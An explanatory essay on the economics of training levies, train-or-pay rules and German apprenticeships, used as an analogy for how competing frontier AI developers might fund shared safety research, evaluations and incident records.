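# Training levies and apprenticeship systems as models for funding shared AI safety work

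## Why do competing firms underfund what they all need?

A training levy is a compulsory charge on employers, usually a share of payroll, that pays for training. Britain ran one from 1964 to 1982 through statutory boards in 28 industries. France began requiring employers to spend a set percentage of payroll on training in 1971. Australia tried a similar rule, met strong opposition from employers' organisations and suspended it in 1994 after four years. Stevens (1999) gives this history in *Should Firms be Required to Pay for Vocational Training?* as background to the old economic question of whether firms, left to themselves, train too few people. Apprenticeships are another way to address this possible shortfall. A firm employs a trainee, usually young and on a low wage, who learns an occupation by combining work in the firm with formal instruction.

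There is a similar worry about artificial intelligence. Several rival companies need the same knowledge about how to make AI systems safe, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that each benefits when others invest in safety but would prefer that others bear the cost. These companies are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A bill that came before the New York State Assembly (2026) in January to amend the state's RAISE Act defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). A "large" frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. California's SB 53 uses the same two thresholds, according to the National Law Review.

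The safety knowledge includes alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. It also includes evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it tends to behave, such as whether it gives expert-level help to someone making a biological weapon. A third form is the incident database, a shared record of cases in which AI systems caused harm or came close to it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international conference of AI scientists, sorts AI safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. Alignment research falls mostly under the first and evaluations mostly under the second, while incident records help with the third.

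### The poaching problem

As early as 1912, the economist Arthur Pigou argued that firms have too little reason to invest in their workers' skills because trained workers can quit and use those skills for someone else. *Beyond Becker* (Acemoglu and Pischke, 1999) begins its survey of the theory of training with Pigou. The problem is commonly called poaching, which means hiring a worker whom another firm has paid to train.

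Suppose that training a worker costs a firm 10 and raises the value of what the worker later produces by 15. The firm trains 100 workers for 1,000, and 40 of them leave for other employers. The 60 who stay produce an extra 900, which is less than the firm spent, so a firm that expects this does not train. But the 40 who leave would have produced an extra 600 for their new employers, bringing the total to 1,500, so society forgoes a net gain of 500. With these numbers, training loses the firm money once more than a third of trainees leave.

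Goodwill is a weak remedy, as an example with two such firms shows. If both train 100 workers and each loses 40 to the other, each ends up with 100 trained workers and a gain of 500. If only one trains, it loses 100, while its rival gains 600 by hiring 40 workers it did not pay to train. Each firm therefore does better by not training, whatever the other does. It gains 600 instead of 500 if its rival trains, and breaks even instead of losing 100 if its rival does not. As a result, neither trains and both gain nothing. Economists call this a free-rider problem. Each party gains from a shared good whether or not it pays, so together they pay too little.

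The arithmetic works only if workers' pay hardly rises when training makes them more productive, so that the firm employing them keeps the entire 15, whether it trained them or hired them from the firm that did. That may be a fair approximation in some labour markets, but it is badly wrong in others, and the best-known objection to the poaching argument starts from those cases.

### Becker's objection

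The American economist Gary Becker distinguished general skills from specific skills. General skills are useful in many firms. His examples are a machinist trained in the army, whose abilities are valuable to steel and aircraft firms, and a doctor who interns at one hospital and can work at others. Specific skills raise productivity only, or mainly, in the firm that teaches them. Examples include astronauts' skills and a new employee's knowledge of how the organisation works. Most training teaches both kinds.

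Becker (1964), in *Investment in Human Capital*, analysed general skills when many employers compete for workers. If training costs 10 and makes a worker worth 15 more to every firm, the firms bid against each other until the wage has risen by 15. The firm that did the training earns nothing extra from the worker even if the worker stays, so it will not pay for the training. But it is willing to provide the training if the trainee pays, and a trainee who accepts wages 10 lower during training and earns 15 more afterwards is 5 better off. The training takes place, society gains 5, and it does not matter to the firm how many of its trainees leave.

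Becker's algebra makes the condition exact. In the training period a firm in a competitive market is in balance when

MP + G = W + C

where MP is what the trainee could have produced by simply working, W is the trainee's wage, C is the full cost of training (including lost output), and G is the return that the firm expects to collect later, meaning the present value of the gap between what the worker produces and what the firm pays. For perfectly general skills, wages rise in step with productivity, the gap is zero, and the equation reduces to W = MP − C. The trainee bears the whole cost through the wage. If instead the firm collects a fraction *a* of the total return, the wage becomes W = MP − (1 − *a*)C, so that each side pays the share of the cost that matches its share of the return. This is the usual case for specific skills. A firm that paid for everything would lose its investment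 whenever a worker quit, and a worker who paid for everything would lose it in a layoff, so Becker expected the two to split both cost and return.

Becker's own example of an employer that breaks these rules is the American military. It paid for much of its recruits' training in skills that civilian employers also wanted, then did not match civilian wages. It recruited easily, but re-enlistment was low among those with marketable skills. Becker reports that well over 90 per cent of US commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces. A firm that had to cover its costs could not have kept training people on these terms.

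On Becker's account, poaching is a symptom, and a shortage of general training suggests that trainees have trouble financing it. He preferred to address that problem directly, through loan insurance, subsidies and better information. Stevens notes that Lees and Chiplin argued in 1970 that Becker had removed the economic justification for Britain's training levy.

### Trainees who cannot pay, and skills that only some firms want

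Becker's solution requires trainees to accept a much lower wage for a year or more, which a young worker without savings may be unable to live on. Borrowing is difficult because a lender cannot repossess a skill, so it cannot serve as security for a loan. If the trainee in the example can give up only 6, nobody supplies the missing 4 and the training does not happen, even though no firm has poached anyone. Demand for the skill may also fall, or the trainee may fail to qualify, and insurance against either is hard to buy. Acemoglu and Pischke add that trainees may not be able to trust an employer, who can pay a low "training" wage and then put them on ordinary production. A court would struggle to tell the difference.

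Credit constraints explain why workers fail to invest in training, but they do not give firms in a fully competitive market a reason to pay for it, since the firms still cannot recover the cost. Firms will pay only if something holds wages below productivity.

The Oxford economist Margaret Stevens developed a more careful version of the poaching argument. It concerns transferable skills, which fall between general and specific skills. Several firms can use these skills, but the market for them is not perfectly competitive. Only a handful of firms may want the skill, their needs may differ, or workers may take a long time to find other employers. In each case, employers can pay skilled workers less than the value of what they produce, so a firm that hires a worker trained elsewhere receives part of the return on training it did not fund. This benefit is an externality because the firm that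 paid for the training cannot capture it.

Suppose training now raises the worker's wage by 5 and productivity by 15, so that whichever firm employs the worker keeps 10, and the chance of leaving is still 40 per cent. The worker expects to gain 5, the training firm 6 and other firms 4, so the worker and the training firm would together pay up to 11. If training costs 10, it goes ahead, unlike in the first example, because the worker now contributes. If it costs 12, it does not, although society would gain 3. If the worker cannot afford to contribute, the firm will not train even at a cost of 10, because it expects to gain only 6. The worker's lack of money then adds to the underinvestment that occurs because some of the gains go to other firms.

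Other firms gain nothing from the training at either extreme of competition. Under perfect competition the worker receives the full 15, leaving nothing for a later employer, and with a single employer the worker has nowhere else to go. This fits the main result of Stevens (1994), *A Theoretical Model of On-the-Job Training with Imperfect Competition*, that the problem is most severe at "intermediate" levels of competition. In the model, too few workers get transferable training, and firms spend too much on skills that are useful only to them, which help to keep workers from leaving.

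The right remedy depends on which failure is at work. Stevens's 1999 paper puts both failures into one model and finds that making firms pay for more training can leave workers and firms better off whatever the cause. But most training levies are set as a proportion of wages, and a levy of that kind deals only with the capital-market problem. It is also not obvious that policy should try to stop workers changing jobs. Stevens's later model, in *Human Capital and Competition* (2013), includes the benefits of workers finding jobs that suit them better. Where an economy could settle into either high or low turnover, she finds that high turnover is better for welfare.

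### How much does poaching deter training?

Becker's strict prediction that firms never pay for general skills does not hold up well. Acemoglu and Pischke point to American temporary-help agencies that teach computer and clerical skills for free to workers who have no obligation to them afterwards, and to consulting firms that pay full salaries during classroom training. Most studies they review do not find that trainees earn less. They accept that Becker's account fits some cases, such as securities brokers who work for close to the minimum wage until they qualify. Ma, Nakab and Vidart (2025), in *Who Pays for Training?*, used data from more than 100 countries and concluded that only models in which firms bear a substantial share of the cost match the evidence. One explanation is that training often raises wages less than productivity.

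Firms pay for some training, but the evidence on whether they pay enough is mixed. Dillon, Kahn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Workforce Development Programs Bridge the Skills Gap?*, studied grants that 18 US states give to firms to train their own workers. The median grant is a modest $1,000 per trainee, and firms typically have to contribute matching money. Firms in more competitive labour markets, where the risk of losing workers is greater, were much more likely to use the grants, and firms that received one then grew faster than similar firms for years. Dillon and colleagues read this as a sign of underinvestment. However, they could see only the grants that states awarded, not the failed applications. Larger and better-paying firms also received a disproportionate share, so the pattern may partly reflect which firms are good at applying.

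*Beyond Training* (Silliman and Willén, 2025) found that Norwegian firms in more competitive labour markets invest more in formal training, and that workers there build skills faster, mostly by teaching themselves informally. These firms may still train less than would be worthwhile for everybody, which the study does not measure. In Germany, *Poaching and Firm-Sponsored Training* (Mohrenweiser, Zwick and Backes-Gellner, 2018) found that few firms with apprentices had suffered poaching, and that those that had hardly changed their training afterwards. This is reassuring about firms that already train, but it is weaker evidence about firms that never started training because they expected to lose people.

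Asking employers does not resolve the matter either because, as Stevens points out, the fear of losing staff that managers describe would also deter training in Becker's competitive market, where firms rightly decline to pay for general skills. It seems safe to conclude that poaching causes some underinvestment in some markets, but how much is not known.

### Two kinds of free riding

A trained worker is a rival good because a worker employed at one firm is not available to another. When a competitor hires the worker away, it gains and the firm that trained the worker loses. A published research result is non-rival, meaning one person can use it without leaving less for others. If one developer publishes a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users, ten others can apply it and it still works as well for the first developer.

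Free riding on a non-rival good does not reduce the payer's benefit, but it can keep the good from being produced. Suppose a safety result costs 10 to produce and is worth 4 to each of five developers. Together they would gain 20, but no single developer will spend 10 to get 4, so the result is never produced. If it were worth 12 to one of the five, that developer would pay for it alone and the others would get it free. This would be unfair to the payer, but it would not reduce the supply of this particular result.

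Firms also protect their spending on training and research in different ways. A firm that fears poaching can raise pay or teach skills that are less useful elsewhere. A firm that has paid for research can keep it secret, but extra users cost nothing, so secrecy wastes whatever the result would have been worth to them, which is 16 out of 20 in the example. Becker rejected the comparison between training and research because a skill belongs to the person who has it, who can pay for it out of higher future wages, whereas an innovation without a patent or secrecy is open to everyone. His answer to the poaching argument therefore doesn't apply to published research, which has no trainee to pay for it.

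*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI. Exploratory safety research has upfront costs and large spillovers, so firms probably supply too little of it, though it is unclear how much exploratory work AI safety will need. Some sharing happens voluntarily, and the 2025 Singapore Consensus lists kinds of research that it would be in developers' own interest to share widely. But developers who are willing to share existing results may still be unwilling to fund new research.

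Both kinds of free riding can involve the same researcher. A developer that trains an alignment researcher may lose her to a competitor, which is poaching, and then read for free the papers she publishes there. Many developers could use the same incident records at once, but they may not have access to them. Under the New York bill, developers must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 72 hours. Those reports are exempt from disclosure under the state's public-records law, and rival developers can count on seeing only an anonymised, aggregated annual summary, starting in 2028.

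## How does a compulsory training levy work?

A compulsory levy makes firms contribute to the cost of training even if they would rather poach trained workers. Whether it also makes them train depends on how closely it ties their payments or grants to the training they provide.

UNESCO's *Global review of training funds* (2022) counted 75 countries with training funds financed by a levy in 2020. Ziderman's *Funding Mechanisms for Financing Vocational Training* (2016) reproduces an older tally of 61 countries, grouped by the levy's purpose. In 27 countries the levy mainly raises revenue for public training colleges. Brazil introduced this approach in the 1940s, and 16 of the 17 Latin American and Caribbean countries in the tally follow it. In the other 34 countries, including 12 of the 14 in Europe, the levy mainly encourages firms to train their own workers.

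Compulsory levies encourage firms to train in two ways. In a levy-grant scheme, all covered firms pay into a fund, which then pays grants to the firms that train. In a train-or-pay scheme, each firm must spend a required amount on training or pay the shortfall as a levy. The French rule of 1971 and Australia's short-lived one were train-or-pay schemes. Ziderman treats train-or-pay as a variant of levy-grant, but the two can affect a firm's decision to train one more worker quite differently.

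### Who pays, who collects and who spends

Governments usually charge the levy as a percentage of a firm's payroll. This is cheap to collect because tax offices already record payrolls. Levies that fund colleges are mostly between 1 and 2 per cent. European rates are often lower. An older comparison by Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, lists 0.3 per cent in Italy, 0.5 per cent in Cyprus and 1 per cent in Ireland.

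Some countries base the levy on something other than payroll. Egypt's is based on company profits and Botswana's on turnover. Denmark charges a fixed sum per employee, about €370 a year in 2016 according to the OECD's *Funding of apprenticeship and the levy in England*. Jordan began in 2008 with a 1 per cent tax on net profits and replaced it a year later with fees for migrants' work permits. The choice of base affects who pays for the training. A payroll levy makes labour more expensive, which may discourage hiring, and employers may recover the money by lowering wages, in which case workers pay for the training even though the law charges employers.

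Most schemes exempt firms below a certain size, because small firms yield little revenue and often get little from the training. When Ziderman described Malaysia's scheme, it charged employers with at least 50 workers 1 per cent of payroll and let smaller ones join at 0.5 per cent.

Either the tax authority or the training fund collects the levy. Tax authorities collect it more efficiently, but the money then passes through the government, and Ziderman reports cases in which governments absorbed it into general revenue. He therefore recommends closed accounts. Less visibly, a government can let the levy money reach the colleges but cut its own contribution to them.

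When a levy funds colleges, a public authority decides what to teach. Under levy-grant schemes, the fund decides which kinds of training qualify, and the firm usually chooses among them. The OECD notes that training that suits an employer may not be what the wider economy needs. Many countries compromise by splitting the levy. South Africa sends 20 per cent to a national fund for strategic projects and disadvantaged groups. Mauritius traditionally gave about half to public colleges and returned a quarter to firms, though the firms' share later rose to about 40 per cent.

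Unclaimed levy money tends to accumulate. A protected source of income gives a fund little reason to economise, and Ziderman lists unspent surpluses and top-heavy bureaucracies among the known risks. He recommends a legal requirement to review the levy rate periodically. Some schemes, including England's, limit how long each firm has to claim funds.

### Quebec's train-or-pay rule

Quebec has had a train-or-pay law since 1995. The current rule, as Revenu Québec's *Contribution to the Workforce Skills Development and Recognition Fund* sets it out, applies to employers with a total payroll above C$2 million:

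payment = the greater of zero and (1% × payroll − eligible training spending)

A firm with a payroll of C$5 million must spend C$50,000 on eligible training or pay the shortfall to a public fund. If it spends C$30,000, it pays C$20,000.

| Eligible training spending (C$) | Payment to the fund (C$) | Total outlay (C$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
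| 80,000 | 0 | 80,000 |

A firm with a payroll of exactly C$2 million owes nothing, but a firm with a payroll a few dollars higher must account for 1 per cent of its whole payroll, or about C$20,000.

Revenu Québec, the provincial tax agency, collects the payment by the end of the following February. The employment minister administers the fund and decides its programmes with a commission of employers, unions, community groups and educators. The fund pays out training grants, so the unspent part of a train-or-pay obligation becomes a small levy-grant scheme. From 2021 the fund took applications only from organisations acting for several firms, such as those representing an industry or region.

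Wages paid to employees during training count as eligible spending if the training is structured and either comes from a recognised provider or forms part of a company plan. Informal training, such as mentoring by a colleague, has recently begun to count too, according to *La formation des employés en entreprise* (2026), a report by Canada's small-business federation (FCEI). The federation welcomes the change, though in its 2022 survey most members with 20 or more employees wanted the law abolished. Firms that hold a quality certificate for their training owe nothing while it is valid, but fewer than 3 per cent of covered employers use one.

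Few employers end up paying the levy. In 2020 Quebec's law covered 9,589 employers, of whom 88.7 per cent declared that they had spent at least 1 per cent of payroll on training. Another 1,086 paid a total of C$29.7 million, or about C$27,000 each. These figures come from the employment ministry's five-yearly report on the law, *Loi favorisant le développement et la reconnaissance des compétences de la main-d'œuvre* (Ministère de l'Emploi et de la Solidarité sociale, 2023).

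### Britain's levy account

Britain's apprenticeship levy took effect in April 2017, and the formula has not changed since:

payment = the greater of zero and (0.5% × pay bill − £15,000)

A firm with a pay bill of £10 million owes 0.5% of it (£50,000) minus a £15,000 allowance, or £35,000 a year. The allowance means that firms pay nothing on the first £3 million, so a firm with a pay bill of £3,010,000 owes £50. The pay bill includes wages, bonuses and commissions. The official guidance, *Pay Apprenticeship Levy*, counts connected companies together, so a large group cannot avoid the levy by splitting into smaller companies.

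HM Revenue and Customs collects the levy monthly, along with income tax, from employers throughout the United Kingdom, and each nation's government decides how the money is spent. In England the payments appear in the employer's online account, and Loughborough University's *Apprenticeship funding explained* describes the money there as ring-fenced for training and assessment. The employer uses it to pay a registered training provider and a separate assessor, but cannot use it for the apprentice's wages. Denmark's levy mainly covers apprentices' wages while they are away at college.

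The government now calls the charge the Growth and Skills Levy. Tolley's *Growth and skills levy (apprenticeship levy)*, a guide for tax practitioners, explains that the change mainly affected which courses the money can buy. According to a comparison by the North East Combined Authority, employers can now spend up to half of it on short "apprenticeship units". The old levy paid only for full apprenticeships of at least 12 months.

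The terms of the accounts changed on 1 August 2026, according to the government factsheet *Growth and Skills Levy reforms*. The government no longer adds 10 per cent to what a firm pays in, a top-up that used to turn £35,000 into £38,500 of training money. New money also expires after 12 months instead of 24. A firm that paid in £35,000 a year and trained nobody could previously build up about £77,000, including the top-up, but in future will have at most £35,000. Money that arrived before August keeps its 24 months, and the oldest money is spent first.

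Once a firm has used up its account, it pays part of the fees for any further apprentice and the government pays the rest. The firm's share was 5 per cent until July, and is now 25 per cent for new apprentices aged 25 and over. Smaller employers, which pay no levy, now get full funding for eligible apprentices under 25. FE Week, a trade newspaper for further education, reported after the 2025 Budget that England had overspent its apprenticeship budget for the first time the year before, which is probably why the government became less generous to large firms.

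### What a levy does to the next training decision

In the poaching example, a firm pays 10 to train a worker who adds 15 to output, but expects to recover only 9 because some trainees leave. A levy can change the firm's incentive to train only if training one more worker alters what the firm pays or receives.

A levy that funds public colleges does not give firms more reason to train. Suppose the two firms in the example pay 200 each. Each owes 200 whether it trains 100 workers or none, so it would still lose 1 on the next trainee. Neither firm starts training, and any firm that did would lose workers exactly as before. If training raises wages, the firm's levy bill also rises slightly.

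The money may still do some good. At the same cost of 10 per trainee, a college can use the 400 to train 40 workers, who add 600 to output, a net gain of 200. The college can also take school leavers and unemployed people whom no firm was going to train. But this only gets around the firms' reluctance to train, and the two firms still miss out on the combined 1,000 they would have gained by training 100 workers each.

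Now suppose a fund pays out the same 400 as grants of 2 per trainee. Training one more worker costs the firm 10, and it recovers 9 from the worker and 2 from the fund, so it gains 1. Any grant above 1 would make training worthwhile. If both firms train 100 workers, each gets its 200 back in grants and is 500 better off, just as if there had been no levy. If one of them stops training, it still gains 600 from the workers it hires away, but it has paid 200 and receives no grant. That leaves it with 400, less than the 500 it would gain by training, whereas without the levy it would have gained more by not training. The fund achieves more than the college did with the same 400 because it covers only a fifth of the cost of each trainee, and the firms pay the rest.

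A grant just above 1 is enough in the example only because training costs 10. If training cost 13, it would still be worth providing, since it adds 15, but a firm that recovers 9 would need a grant of more than 4. A grant of 6, which is what other firms expect to gain from each trainee, makes training profitable for the firm whenever it adds more than it costs. A larger grant would pay for some training that costs more than it adds.

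Administrators of real funds do not know these numbers. A firm that loses only one trainee in twenty expects to recover 14.25 and would train without any help, so a grant to it is deadweight. Ziderman calls these payments windfalls, and they reduce the advantage over the college.

Refunding unclaimed money to firms can also weaken the incentive to train. If the fund divided it equally between the two firms, the one that stopped training would get back 100 of the 200 it had failed to claim. This refund would raise its gain from 400 to 500, the same as if it had trained, so it would no longer have a reason to train. With several hundred firms, each firm's refund would be too small to matter, but with only a handful, refunds could remove much of the incentive.

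A train-or-pay rule gives firms a very strong incentive to train until they reach the required spending, and none after that. For example, if the Quebec firm with a payroll of C$5 million spends C$10,000 to train each worker and expects to recover C$9,000, it loses C$1,000 per trainee, so without the law it trains nobody. With the law, its first five trainees cost nothing extra, because it would otherwise have to pay the same C$50,000, and it recovers C$9,000 from each. A sixth would cost the full C$10,000, more than the firm expects to recover, so it stops at five.

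A firm that was already spending C$80,000 doesn't respond. It owes no levy whether or not it trains another worker, so the next trainee costs what it would have cost without the law. The firm may be losing trainees to its rivals and training fewer than would be worthwhile for everybody, but the rule doesn't change that.

Quebec's totals fit this pattern. Covered employers reported about C$1.0 billion of training in 2020 on payrolls of C$107 billion, just under 1 per cent. Since nearly nine in ten of them declared at least 1 per cent, very few can have declared much more. Employers may stop training at the threshold, or they may only stop adding up their receipts there, since further paperwork has no benefit. The figures don't show which is happening, or how many firms would have reached 1 per cent without the law. Dostie, Merrigan and Dufour (2026), in *Quebec's 1% Act at 30*, concluded that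 the law makes employers more likely to offer training, but that poor data make its effectiveness hard to judge.

Training that costs the firm nothing also creates a quality problem. A firm below the threshold would rather buy any slightly useful course than pay the fund, so it may buy one that costs 10 and returns 1. A firm that receives a grant of 2 would still have to pay 8 itself, so it would refuse that course. The ministry acknowledges that it cannot assess the quality of the training employers choose. Firms can also meet the requirement by relabelling, which means renaming or reshaping what they already do so that it counts. Recognising informal training is fairer to small firms, which rely on it heavily, but it also lets more existing activity count, so fewer firms have a reason to do anything new.

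Some levy-grant schemes work in much the same way because they cap each firm's grants. According to Ziderman, Malaysia's fund reimbursed approved training expenses only up to the amount of levy the firm had paid that year. Firms could therefore recover their levy by training, but had to pay for any training beyond that limit themselves. The OECD found that large English employers similarly saw their accounts as money to use if they possibly could.

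England's arrangement differs from Malaysia's in what happens when the account is empty. Suppose training a worker costs 10, of which 4 is fees and the rest is wages and lost output. While the account has money, the firm bears only 6 and recovers 9. Once the account is empty, the firm pays a quarter of the fees for an apprentice aged 25 or over. It then bears 7 and still gains 2, whereas a Quebec firm past its threshold would lose 1. Before August, the English firm would have gained 2.8. The cut in government support has therefore weakened the incentive for firms that train beyond what their levy pays for, while the shorter expiry period has strengthened it for firms with unused money in their accounts.

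## Why do German firms train apprentices without a national levy?

Germany has no national training levy, and no law requires firms to take on apprentices, yet nearly one firm in five trained them in 2022. According to the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training (BIBB, 2026), these firms invested about €9.7 billion in the 2022/23 training year, after deducting the value of the apprentices' work. They made this investment even though apprentices can leave for a competitor as soon as they qualify. If poaching deterred firms as strongly as supporters of levies argue, Germany should have far fewer apprentices.

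### How the dual system works

Germans call their apprenticeships "dual" because apprentices learn both at a firm and at a public vocational school. To train apprentices, a firm needs a permit from its local chamber, which checks that the firm meets the Vocational Training Act's requirements for equipment and trainers. Chambers are public-law bodies that the firms in their area must join, with separate ones for industry and commerce and for the craft trades. Firms that train nobody therefore still help to pay for the chamber.

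The firm and the apprentice, usually a school leaver, sign a training contract for one of more than 320 occupations, and the chamber registers the contract. Each occupation has a national curriculum that sets the minimum skills and the length of training, typically three or three and a half years. A firm therefore cannot confine an apprentice to the few tasks that only it needs. The apprentice spends three or four days a week in the firm, learning mostly by working, and one or two days at the school, which teaches general subjects and the theory of the occupation.

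The chamber monitors training in the firm and holds an intermediate exam about halfway through and a final exam at the end. The apprentice leaves with graded certificates that any employer in the occupation can understand. The training contract then expires, and a firm that wants to keep the worker has to make a job offer, as any other employer would. It cannot reclaim its training costs or bind the apprentice in advance to stay. Stockinger and Zwick (2017) point out in *Apprentice Poaching in Regional Labor Markets* that competitors know which local firms train in which occupations, and that all apprentices in the same occupation and region finish on the same day.

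Unions and employers' associations negotiate apprentices' pay sector by sector. By law, firms outside these agreements must pay at least 80 per cent of the negotiated rate, and the chambers check the contracts. Unions and employers' associations also help to write the curricula and sit on the examination boards. Inside the firm, a works council elected by the employees has a legal say in how training is carried out.

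### What an apprentice costs a firm

BIBB has surveyed firms seven times since 1980 about the costs and benefits of training. For the latest survey it questioned 3,207 firms with apprentices and calculated average costs and benefits per apprentice for the 2022/23 training year.

| Average per apprentice, 2022/23 | € |
|---|---|
| Apprentice's pay, social contributions and benefits | 15,808 |
| Trainers' time | 6,471 |
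| Equipment and materials | 1,148 |
| Other costs, such as chamber fees and outside courses | 2,783 |
| **Gross cost** | **26,210** |
| Apprentice's productive output, including €254 in grants | 18,124 |
| **Net cost** | **8,086** |

BIBB values an apprentice's output at what the firm would have paid other employees to do the same work. If an apprentice does a skilled job half as well as a skilled worker, an hour of the apprentice's work is valued at 30 minutes of a skilled worker's wage costs. More than half of the total value came from skilled tasks, and most of the rest from simple ones.

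Net cost varies widely. Apprentices' output exceeded their cost in 26 per cent of cases, while another 16 per cent cost their firms more than €20,000 a year. In three-year occupations, average net cost fell from €11,818 in the first year to €3,534 in the third, as apprentices took on more skilled work. Firms with a training workshop, where apprentices practise away from production, paid €13,692 a year, twice as much as firms without one.

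Swiss firms do better from a similar system. In the same year, they gained an average of just over 4,500 francs per apprentice, and 71 per cent of apprenticeships yielded a net gain during the training itself, according to the Swiss Federal University for Vocational Education and Training, EHB (2025). A firm that gains during the training has enough reason to train, even if the apprentice leaves afterwards.

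Many German firms may be in the same position. Mohrenweiser and Zwick (2008), in *Why Do Firms Train Apprentices?*, doubted BIBB's earlier finding that 96 per cent of training firms faced net costs. They used data on German establishments from 1997 to 2002 to estimate how current profit per employee changes when a firm employs an apprentice instead of an unskilled or semi-skilled worker. Profit rose with the share of apprentices in commercial, trade, craft and construction occupations and fell only in manufacturing. On this evidence, most firms outside manufacturing recover their training costs before the apprentice qualifies.

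BIBB's current figures only partly agree, since they still put the net cost of an apprentice in a commercial occupation at €7,237 a year. BIBB's estimates rely on managers' judgments of how apprentices and trainers spend their time, while profits reflect many things besides training. But both sources find that technical and manufacturing apprenticeships cost firms more than commercial ones, and the more expensive apprenticeships most need an explanation.

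### Why firms pay for general skills

Most of what an apprentice learns is useful to any employer in the same occupation, so on Becker's account the firm would not pay for it. Acemoglu and Pischke argued in papers from 1998 and 1999 that the German labour market works differently.

Let τ be the amount of training, f(τ) what the worker then produces, w(τ) the worker's pay and c(τ) the cost of training. The firm's profit is

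f(τ) − w(τ) − c(τ)

and a little more training pays for the firm as long as

f′(τ) − w′(τ) > c′(τ)

where the dashes mean the increase from one more unit of training. In Becker's competitive market the left side is zero. If pay rises more slowly than output, the firm will pay for some training, even in completely general skills. Economists call this wage compression, because pay differs less between skilled and unskilled workers than their output does.

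Even a firm that pays workers less than they produce gains from training only if it raises output by more than pay, and by enough to cover the cost. Suppose that an unskilled worker produces 100 and earns 90, and that training costs 10 and raises output to 115. If pay then rises to 105, the firm earns 10 from the worker with or without training, so it has no reason to train. If pay rises only to 93, the firm earns 22 instead of 10, and the extra 12 covers the cost. The firm also needs at least a five-in-six chance of keeping the worker. If the worker had a 40 per cent chance of leaving, as in the earlier poaching example, the firm would expect to gain only 7.2 and would not train.

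The 1998 paper attributes the compression to what a firm learns about its apprentices over several years. The firm keeps the good ones and lets some of the weaker ones go. Other employers cannot tell them apart, so they assume that those who leave are worse than average and offer them less. Good workers therefore get no better offer elsewhere, so the training firm can pay them less than they produce. This gap grows with training because skills add more to the output of able workers than to that of weaker ones.

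Acemoglu and Pischke tested this on apprentices who had left for compulsory military service. These workers earned more than apprentices who stayed, as the theory predicts, since other employers had no reason to think the firm had let them go. In the model, an economy can also settle into either of two patterns. In one, few workers quit and other employers are wary of those who do, so firms can hold pay down and train a lot. In the other, many workers quit for ordinary reasons, so leaving carries no stigma and firms train little. If this is right, a country could copy Germany's curricula and exams without reaching its level of training.

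Graded exams reduce this advantage by showing other firms what an apprentice can do. Stockinger and Zwick respond that exams reveal technical skills but not others, such as reliability. They add that newly qualified workers rarely move far and lose pay if they change occupation, which limits their choice of employers.

Union pay scales can also compress wages. Suppose a collective agreement sets a minimum of 100 for a job in which an untrained worker produces 90 and a trained one 105. If a firm has to employ someone and pays 100 either way, training turns a loss of 10 into a gain of 5. But firms may instead avoid hiring unskilled workers, so a higher minimum does not always lead to more training.

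### Screening, hiring costs and collective pressure

A firm that trains apprentices can watch them work for three years before deciding whether to offer them permanent jobs, which is a far better test than an interview. This helps the firm avoid hiring the wrong people, which is valuable even if it pays the going rate to those it keeps.

Training apprentices also saves firms the cost of hiring from outside. BIBB put this at €13,689 on average for a skilled worker, though half of firms spent less than €5,700. Advertising and selection made up only €1,577 of the average, and the rest was further training and the new recruit's lower output while settling in. Average hiring costs have risen by 65 per cent since 2012/13, compared with 28 per cent for the net cost of training.

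BIBB's averages allow a rough calculation of whether these savings cover the cost of training. A three-year apprenticeship costs about €23,300 net, and 62 per cent of apprentices are still with the firm a year after qualifying. The firm therefore spends about €37,600 for each worker it keeps, some €24,000 more than it would spend on hiring one. This comparison leaves out the output that firms lose while they search for a worker, which took about four months on average in 2022/23. Even so, a firm with average costs probably has to earn back a good part of its spending by paying its former apprentices less than they produce. It has limited time to do so, since only 36 per cent of them are still there after five years. Large firms are more likely to recover their costs because they keep more than 80 per cent for at least a year, compared with about half in firms with fewer than ten employees.

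Firms may also train because others expect it of them. Mohrenweiser and Zwick cite research suggesting that unions and works councils can lead firms to accept net costs, and the local chamber and neighbours may be less friendly to a firm known for not training. This pressure is hard to measure, and it has not stopped firms from leaving the system. The share of firms that train fell from 24.1 per cent in 2007 to 18.9 per cent in 2022, while the average net cost per apprentice rose by about half after inflation. Most of the decline was among firms with fewer than ten employees, where net costs rose by 77 per cent.

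Managers mostly say they train to meet staffing needs. More than three quarters of training firms told BIBB that gaining skilled workers for the long term was a very important reason for training. Among firms that did not train, 43 per cent agreed that they saw no future need for such workers. Many firms without apprentices are therefore not free riding in any useful sense, because they would have no job for the person they trained.

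### Have German firms solved the poaching problem?

Mohrenweiser and colleagues found few victims of poaching, but this finding depends on a strict definition. A firm may be glad to see a weak apprentice go, so a departure alone doesn't show poaching. The researchers used records from 1999 to 2003 that link workers to their employers, and ranked the apprentices within each firm and occupation by productivity. They counted a firm as a victim if its best apprentice left on qualifying, stayed in the occupation and earned more at the new firm than the next-best graduate earned at the old one. Such a firm had kept another graduate, so it evidently had jobs to fill, but it had lost the one it would most have wanted.

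An early version of the paper, from 2011, found that 2.9 per cent of training firms were victims of poaching. This is a lower bound because the method excludes firms with only one apprentice in an occupation and firms that kept none of their graduates, and both kinds are probably at greater risk. The victims were more often in a temporary downturn and unable to match an outside offer, while the firms that hired from them were growing.

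The estimated effect of poaching on training shrank as the research progressed. In the 2011 version, firms whose workers were poached cut their share of new apprentices the following year. A 2013 summary describes the reduction as slight, and the published article concludes that these firms hardly changed their training. None of the versions reports that they raised the pay of newly qualified workers to keep them.

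Stockinger and Zwick applied the same method to regions. Earlier studies in Britain, Italy and Switzerland had found that firms train less where many employers compete for the same workers, and researchers had mostly attributed this to poaching. Stockinger and Zwick confirmed that German firms in such regions train fewer apprentices and are more likely to have them poached. But the poached firms did not cut their training afterwards, and there were too few of them to explain the regional gap. Training costs more in these regions, and firms keep fewer of their graduates. They can also find good workers trained elsewhere more easily and hire them relatively cheaply.

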